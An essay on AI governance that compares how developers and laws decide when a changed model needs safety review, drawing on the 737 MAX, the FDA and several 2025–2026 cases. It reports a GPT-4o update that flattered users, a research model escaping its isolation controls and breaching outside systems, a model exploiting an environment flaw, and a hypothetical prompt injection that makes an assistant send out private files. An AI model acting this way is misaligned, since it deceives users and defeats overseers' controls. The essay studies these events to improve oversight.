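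AI developers often have to decide whether a changed model needs review because models are easy to change. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then gives it further training, called post-training, which shapes its skills and manner. The developer can repeat post-training at any time and release the new version under the same product name. It can also give the model new tools, or let it use more computing power on each answer, without retraining it.

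### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model's responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

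OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. For each update, its engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined the promising ones into a single model, and evaluated that model before release.

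The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. The thumbs-up signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

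OpenAI did test the combined model, so this was not a case of reviewing the parts and never the whole. The checks gave a mixed picture:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behavior | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, aimed mainly at misuse and serious harm | No measure of flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
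| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |

The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Its managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease, and they chose to rely on the results, which the company later called "the wrong call".

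The user trial was the weakest reason to go ahead, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated their approval as evidence that the training had worked. People tend to like flattery, at least for a few days, so the trial was very unlikely to expose the fault.

OpenAI said it would formally consider behavior before each launch and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was not numerical. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It concluded that no launch is "small" and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update because it expected the effects to be slight.

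OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake and did not say who overruled the testers or how many had objected. But it admitted that it released the update despite a warning, and a company would have little reason to invent that.

### Rules that look for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI had adopted the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April, nine days before the update. The framework did not catch the flattery because it was designed for other risks. It concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

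Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Each company sets levels of dangerous capability in advance and commits to certain precautions when a model reaches them. How a change is classified therefore depends mostly on whether the new version can do something dangerous that earlier versions could not. A version that is no more capable but behaves worse may not trigger any review or precautions.

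This focus is defensible because a company that gave every update the same scrutiny would either release very little or review each update superficially. OpenAI gave a similar reason for relying on tests it could easily repeat, with occasional deeper studies. It said it could now improve and release models more often than before. The risk is that a company looking for changes in ability will miss a change in behavior.

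### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a new risk analysis in two main cases. The first is when the company releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of automating research, than the models it has analyzed. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days.

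The first trigger requires Anthropic to compare a new model with models it has already analyzed, not just with the last version it released. If it made five small improvements in a row without analyzing any of them, it would have to compare the fifth with the version before the first, so small changes could not add up to a large one without triggering a review. But the trigger sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic decides what it means.

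As a regular check, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released an update just after that date and judged that it did not need its own analysis, the next report to cover it could come about seven months later. The public might still have some information in the meantime, because Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with new models.

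The policy covers changes to safeguards as well as to models. If a Risk Report describes a precaution, Anthropic must either keep it or report noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. The company can therefore weaken a precaution before explaining the change, although it has promised to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

Anthropic's own specialists write the Risk Report. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The report needs their approval only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

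Outside reviewers see a report only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic must commission an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

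Reviewers may criticize Anthropic freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the company's reports as a way to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk too high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a report could put pressure on Anthropic and governments, but it would not stop the release of the model it describes.

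Employees may be a stronger check. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full report, so any of them who thought the company had misclassified a model would at least know what it had written about that model. At Boeing, some of the people who approved the MCAS redesign said they had never heard of the most alarming test result. Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were sound.

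Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the people who apply the threshold also propose where it should be. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, and Anthropic publishes a record of the differences. Anthropic suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

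### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated model if there is a plausible chance that it will reach a danger level that existing safeguards do not cover. Of the two levels, "High" requires adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development as well. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

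A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, covers the company's legal duties. It provides for a new report on a model if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether a full assessment is necessary.

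In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it is first released. It also assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. This is close to Anthropic's test, and neither test would require a review of an update that only made a model more flattering.

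| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment | A significantly more capable model, or a significantly riskier internal one | A plausible chance of reaching a new danger level | A new model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
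| Who is told | Board, Trust, staff and the public | Board committee, and the public through system cards | The public through model reports, and governments in some serious cases |
| Whether an outsider can overrule under the framework | No | No | No |

Companies sometimes classify their own models in ways that are inconvenient for them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, met the Critical level for cyberattacks. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had given that rating, which brought extra obligations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead.

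The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August, as Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. It may have had good reason to, since the old text left the Critical safeguards undefined, but the model's developer was still the one deciding which safeguards would be enough.

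### From research to staff use to release

A model can do harm before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model that the company did not plan to release got past the controls separating it from the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review required only before public release would have come too late.

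OpenAI described its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the three stages a model now passes through. To move to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment without internet access. The company does not yet trust alignment (training that makes a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, so it relies on isolation and monitors everything its frontier models produce.

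The first review comes before employees start using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI regards the start of this use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computer systems. Reviewers look at two kinds of tests. Some check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in similar situations. The company also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because cheating is easier to catch when the model writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

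OpenAI staff then use the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Before release, the company runs more tests and checks the monitoring alerts from staff use for changes in the model's behavior. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

The period of staff use could help with problems like the one in GPT-4o, because it produces evidence from real work over a longer time than a trial does. It would help most if someone were assigned to follow up vague complaints. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and those who use the model mainly for programming might not notice that it flatters people who ask for personal advice.

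The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. If the group does not have to examine every decision, someone has to choose which ones it sees, and that choice is also a change classification. For Astra, OpenAI required an evaluation of the model's alignment before wider use inside the company.

Reviews between stages also don't cover changes made within a stage. A model in training changes continuously, and OpenAI can update a released model without moving it to a new stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, addresses changes during training. It argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI calls this an aim and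 concedes that it would be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation.

An incident two months before the November account shows why a review before training is not enough. On 20 September, a model working on a search task found a flaw in the settings of its isolated environment and used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

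### Outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The published plan includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and resolving disputes.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilot program fell well short of what the company had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

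Assessors' access is probably the right thing to argue about first. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but that power did not help with MCAS because the engineers who could have objected did not know about the redesign. An assessor who can see the test results and talk to employees might learn of a disputed classification in time to raise it. However, the program's stated purpose is to give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, which does not by itself delay a release.

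### What the law counts as a changed model

Four sets of legal rules deal with changed AI, and they use different tests.

| Rule | What counts as a change that needs action | When it applies | Who applies the test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | A change to a system already on the market that the original assessment did not plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | With the rules on high-risk systems, originally due from August 2026 | The company that provides the system |
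| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, which the law does not define | 1 January 2026 | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Wording close to California's, after amendments in 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The developer |

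The first definition is the most precise, but it applies to high-risk AI *systems*, such as software that an employer uses to choose among job applicants, and not to models such as GPT-4o themselves. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the law. A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing planned changes in the original one. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider carries out the assessment itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

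General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run. An update to GPT-4o would therefore not count as a new model in Europe, however much it changed the model's behavior. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

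The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the Act. Its central test is whether the reasons a developer gave for accepting the risks still hold, whatever the size of the change. This is much closer to the question Boeing needed to ask about its MCAS safety assessment after March 2016. If a deliberate change to the model undermines those reasons, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. In its framework, OpenAI summarizes the duty to update but leaves out this deadline.

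Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. A company that releases models in quick succession could use the second exception, although the replacement would need its own assessment.

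The developer sends these reports to the EU's AI Office, so in Europe an outside authority at least receives the reasoning. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand changes to a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal. This power comes closer than anything else in these rules to letting an outsider overrule the company, but it is most useful once the Commission knows something is wrong.

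### California's undefined phrase

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay outside the law by postponing the last part of the training and calling it an update. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall below the threshold, but another 2 × 10²⁵ in post-training would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and bring the model under the law.

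The law requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report.

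California makes the developer write down its rule for classifying changes, which no law required of Boeing. This has some value because outsiders can compare the rule with what the company does, but the company can choose a lenient or vague rule. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that California requires, yet the framework does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". It describes what triggers an update to a report only for models subject to the European law. The nearest equivalent for California is a provision for lighter tests, which OpenAI says it may run from time to time.

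Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy should not be read as its answer to California's question.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new version of its programming model, on 5 February 2026. Days later the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety framework. Fortune reported the complaint and OpenAI's response on 10 February.

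OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, the first of its models to get that rating. It had no definite proof that the model had reached that level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The argument was about which precautions the rating required. OpenAI had published a report on the model, and nobody disputed that it needed one. The argument therefore resembles the question of Boeing's severity rating for MCAS more than the question of whether the redesign needed review.

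The 2025 Preparedness Framework lists requirements for models rated High for cyberattacks, including safeguards against misalignment (behavior the developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex into use without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that OpenAI's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

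The text partly supports both sides. The item on misalignment contains no condition about autonomy, which supports the complaint. But in the same row of the table, OpenAI writes that the risk arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Elsewhere, the framework says that a model with long-range autonomy needs a report on misalignment safeguards if it is also rated High. That rule would add little if every model rated High for cyberattacks needed the safeguards anyway, although it also covers biological and chemical risks. The column containing the item is headed "guidelines", which gives OpenAI a little more latitude.

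The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. A requirement in a list normally applies as written, and OpenAI could have included a condition if it meant one to apply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, wrote in an X post quoted by Fortune that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI also used two different standards of proof for the same model. It assumed the higher rating for cyberattacks because it could not rule that rating out. For autonomy, it accepted indirect tests as enough to rule out the ability, and because of this finding it did not have to apply the additional safeguards. The difference may have been technically justified, for instance if the autonomy results were far from borderline. If not, OpenAI should have been cautious about autonomy too.

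The July breach shows that the risk the disputed safeguards were meant to address was real, because a model escaped its controls while running inside OpenAI. That model was a later one than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum that Congress set for aircraft manufacturers that withhold safety information. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which replaced the High and Critical ratings with three numbered tiers for legal purposes. OpenAI commits in it to apply "appropriate" safeguards, but the framework omits the item about large-scale internal deployment. It would be harder to make a similar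 complaint about a later model under this framework.

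## How far the aviation case applies to AI models

Writers on AI governance began using the 737 MAX as a warning before the FAA let it fly again. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) presents the crashes as a failure of self-regulation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from them that auditors of AI companies must be independent third parties. AI developers make the kind of decision that Boeing made in March 2016, but aircraft and AI models differ enough that a remedy for one may not suit the other.

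### Where the two cases match

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the MAX crashes. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. It describes how people, even when acting in good faith, come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal after they have repeated it enough times without anything bad happening.

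The clearest similarity is that the developer labels its own change. Barkett and colleagues call this the same "self-certification" that congressional investigators criticized at Boeing. The term is slightly imprecise, since an AI company also writes most of the rules it certifies against. *Frontier AI Auditing* emphasizes the extent of Boeing's self-certification, which it puts at 96 percent of the MAX's parts. But for MCAS, the amount of delegation mattered less than the FAA's dependence on Boeing to describe the change. A reviewer of AI models could easily become just as dependent on the developer.

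Labeling a change as larger also adds time and expense in both industries. AI developers rarely face a financial cost as exact as the discount Boeing promised Southwest, but a longer review delays a release while competitors continue. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure reverses the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that a release is dangerous.

Developers in both industries reuse old safety evidence after changing a product, as Boeing did with its assessment of the high-speed MCAS. The Federation of American Scientists similarly complains that AI companies test models before release but not adequately afterwards, as the models change. Reusing evidence is often sensible, as it was for the parts of the 737 that the MAX left unchanged, but the evidence stops being valid when a change removes a condition it depended on. Boeing's assessment depended on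 the first version of MCAS acting only at high g-force, and the redesign removed that condition.

MCAS is a better example of one large change labelled as small than of small changes adding up. Boeing's leaders approved the move to low speed at a single meeting. Barkett and colleagues describe a system that grew over the course of development, with each step assessed as acceptable. They include the reliance on one sensor among the steps, but MCAS on the MAX already used one sensor before the redesign. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which combined several adjustments, is closer to a case of accumulation.

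### Where they differ

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The system of delegation that approved MCAS also approved many aircraft that have flown safely for years. The researchers also accept that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough. OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for flattery, a risk it had already discussed, supports that doubt.

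They also admit that frequent changes to a company's safety policy could be a sign of drift or of learning. To tell which, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. This may be hard. OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, but also just as Astra was approaching the Critical level. A researcher would need many revisions from several companies to see a pattern.

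Three other differences are missing from the limits they list. Most AI developers hold no certificate and exercise no public power. Boeing's representatives were acting for the FAA, so when they kept a concern to themselves, the public lost a check it relied on. An AI company's safety staff act only for the company, so reforms that protect delegates from their managers, or let the regulator reject delegates, would not apply to them.

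This is a good objection to copying aviation's institutions, but it doesn't make the developer's own judgment more reliable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation assumes a system is invalid until someone shows otherwise, while AI practice assumes a deployment is valid until something goes wrong. It recommends aviation's default for high-stakes AI. Its description of AI practice is too sweeping now that OpenAI requires a safety review before its own staff use a new frontier model. The MAX case also shows a weakness in aviation's default, which protects people only if someone recognizes that the old evidence no longer covers the system.

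AI models also change far more often than aircraft. The FAA spent 60,000 hours recertifying the MAX. If a developer updated a model every week, giving each update that many hours of review would take around 1,560 full-time staff, more than the FAA's certification staff for the whole country. Reviewers could not examine every change in full, but they could still look briefly at each one. Frequent change also gives small differences more chances to accumulate.

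The objection about design documents seems the most damaging to the comparison. Anyone who compared two versions of Boeing's internal coordination sheet could see that the limit on MCAS had risen. Retraining a language model changes a vast set of numbers that nobody can read this way, so the developer has to run the model to find out how it behaves. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are harder to see and measure than a worn seal on a rocket, and think this makes the danger greater. They may be right, but the difficulty also weakens the most obvious remedy for the MCAS failure, which is to get the right document to the right engineer. That remedy works better for changes to what surrounds the model, because a developer can list which tools the model may use, how long it may run and when it must ask permission as exactly as Boeing listed the stabilizer's limit.

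The last difference is that a hosted model can be fixed faster than an aircraft. It runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can retest it and replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within about five days of starting to release it, whereas the MAX was grounded for about 20 months.

Quick withdrawal helps only if the harm is slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Knight Capital, a trading firm, made over four million trades and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a repurposed setting reactivated an old function, which led to the trades. Nobody had acted on the 97 automated alerts that Knight's systems issued before the market opened. Part of the trouble came from equipment that the change had left alone,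 as with the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors.

A chatbot that flatters people probably does most of its harm slowly enough for a rollback to help, but a model that can send messages or move money may do its harm too quickly. A developer also can't recall a model that it has published for anyone to download. Even when a product can be withdrawn, someone has to decide to withdraw it. The FAA could have grounded the MAX right after the Lion Air crash, but it took four and a half months to do so.

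### An assistant that grows by small steps

An invented example shows how different arrangements for classifying changes might work. A company reviews a chat assistant that can only write answers. It accepts the risk mainly because a person will read each answer before it has any effect. Over the next year, the company releases five updates without retraining the model.

| Version | What changes | Longest run without a person |
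|---|---|---|
| Original | Writes answers only | 15 minutes |
| Update 1 | Reads web pages | 30 minutes |
| Update 2 | Runs code in an isolated workspace | 1 hour |
| Update 3 | Opens the user's email and files, but asks before sending each message | 2 hours |
| Update 4 | Lets the user approve a whole task instead of each message | 4 hours |
| Update 5 | Starts tasks on a schedule | 8 hours |

After update 4, a stranger could hide instructions in a web page telling the assistant to email out the user's private files. The attack needs the web access from update 1, the files from update 3 and the looser approval from update 4, so no single update creates the danger. The original review may still describe the model correctly, but its reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

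### The developer classifies each change

If the company decides for itself which changes need safety review, it will catch the problems its staff already worry about. This approach costs little and doesn't delay changes the company considers safe. The company's engineers also know the product better than any outsider.

The team that built update 4 could easily miss its danger, because they would probably see it as a convenience that spares users a string of pop-up questions. They would check that the new approval button worked, but might not ask what a hostile web page could do with it, since another team had added web access months earlier without trouble. The company would do better if someone had the job of comparing each version with the one originally reviewed, instead of with last month's.

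Boeing's decision not to revise its safety assessment in 2016 was a classification of this kind. Its engineers had the new limit in their records and had the technical knowledge to understand it, so lack of expertise does not explain the result.

### Fixed triggers

Under this arrangement, certain changes require a fresh review whatever the developer thinks of them. Suppose one rule requires a review when a version can run more than twice as long as before. If "before" means the previous version, no update requires a review, because each one exactly doubles the time. If it means the last fully reviewed version, update 2 requires a review at one hour, four times the original limit, and update 4 requires another at four hours.

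The review of update 4 would come at the right moment, but only by luck. A better set of triggers would include any update that gives the model a new power to act outside the conversation or reduces the need for human approval. Even these would miss changes that nobody thought to list, such as the retraining that made GPT-4o flatter users but gave it no new powers. Developers could also design updates to stay just under a threshold, and reviewers would spend time on harmless changes that cross one.

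Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, because they think organizations drift toward disaster while following the rules. This is a fair warning about what happens after a change triggers a safety review, since a company can do the required review and still accept a bad assumption.

The 2016 redesign raised the limit on MCAS more than fourfold, which would have crossed almost any sensible threshold for safety review. Boeing's engineers would then have had to persuade a reviewer that the higher limit only made up for the lower speed. But someone would have had to set the threshold before anyone knew that MCAS would matter.

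### An outside reviewer sees every change

An outside reviewer who sees all five updates can choose which to examine. Reading short descriptions of 500 changes a year, at an hour each, would take one person about three months. If the reviewer kept a running list of everything the assistant could do, the combination in update 4 would be fairly easy to notice.

The reviewer would still depend on the descriptions. "Users can now approve a task in one step" sounds harmless, much as a Boeing manager's email made the redesigned MCAS sound like a fix for a rare problem at high altitude. A reviewer who received only that email in 2016 might well have let the change pass. The coordination sheet showed the new limit, so a reviewer who also had the sheet could have asked for the analysis behind it.

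In December 2026, Congress was considering several forms of outside review, none of which had become law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

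| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

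The SAFE draft comes closest to letting an outsider see changes as they happen. Under it, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

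The effect of the SAFE draft or the MONITOR Act on the invented assistant depends on what counts as a new model or a new deployment. If an update that only adds permissions does not count, all five updates would fall outside both proposals, because the company never retrained the model. The definition matters more under a licensing system, since a developer that can call its product an update does not have to wait for approval.

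Another weakness of the SAFE draft is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. The assistant took 12 months to go from answering questions to working alone for eight hours.

### Whether outside reviewers would have the skill and independence

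The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects on practical grounds to a federal blueprint from OpenAI that also relies on outside audits. It argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Barkett and colleagues add that people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. These objections apply more strongly to judging whether a model is safe than to noticing that it has changed, because a reviewer does not need new methods to see, for example, that an assistant can now send email without asking.

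Government reviewers may also be unpredictable. In August 2026, five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained about the Trump administration's handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the standards opaque. The senators were criticizing their political opponents, but a developer that cannot tell what a reviewer wants has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Schiff's own bill would, in Hashim and colleagues' view, turn the administration's current approach into a formal licensing system, which is consistent with his complaint if the law sets clearer standards.

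Supporters of the bills mostly emphasize independence. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Aviation is at least a partial exception, since Boeing's employees made most of the findings on the MAX. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government. Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies the same month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

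The hard part is deciding who hires the reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire licensed verification organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this kind of arrangement. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept the client's description of a change, even if a license discourages outright dishonesty. Barkett and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer pay for evaluations. They point to the NTSB as a model of independence, although it investigates accidents and plays no part in approving designs beforehand.

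The SAFE draft avoids the problem of payment by using government evaluators. But public employees can also grow close to the company they oversee. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites a 2012 investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general into the FAA's oversight of Boeing. FAA staff had recommended removing an administrator of Boeing's delegated unit. When their recommendation was overturned, they took this as evidence that FAA managers were too close to the company. An evaluator working inside an AI company would learn about changes sooner than the FAA's engineers learned about MCAS, but would still need managers willing to act on an objection.

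### A range of changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new authorization for each significant change to a device. A manufacturer that expects to keep changing its device can describe the future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

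The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version is dated 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2024), the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and include an assessment of them. RAPS (2024) reported that the 2024 guidance added a section on tracking a device's versions.

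For example, the maker of software that detects broken bones in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The maker might also promise to release a new version only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of images. A version that detected tumors instead would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

A narrow plan for the chat assistant might allow web access and an isolated workspace, with runs of up to an hour. The company could release updates 1 and 2 once they passed the agreed tests, but it would have to seek approval for update 3. A plan covering all five updates might be even more useful, because the reviewer would see web access, private files and looser approval together before the company built any of them.

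The main difficulty comes early, when the company must know what it wants to build and the reviewer must judge products that do not exist yet. Many AI developers probably could not predict a year of updates very accurately. An assistant could also pass all the plan's tests and still behave badly in ways they do not measure. The developer still decides, at least at first, whether a change fits the plan, but that question is narrower than whether the change is "significant", and an auditor can check the answer against a written text.

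Such a plan also needs someone with authority to approve it. A regulator can already keep a medical device off the market, but a US developer of chat assistants would have to approve its own plan unless something like the MONITOR Act's licensing system were in place.

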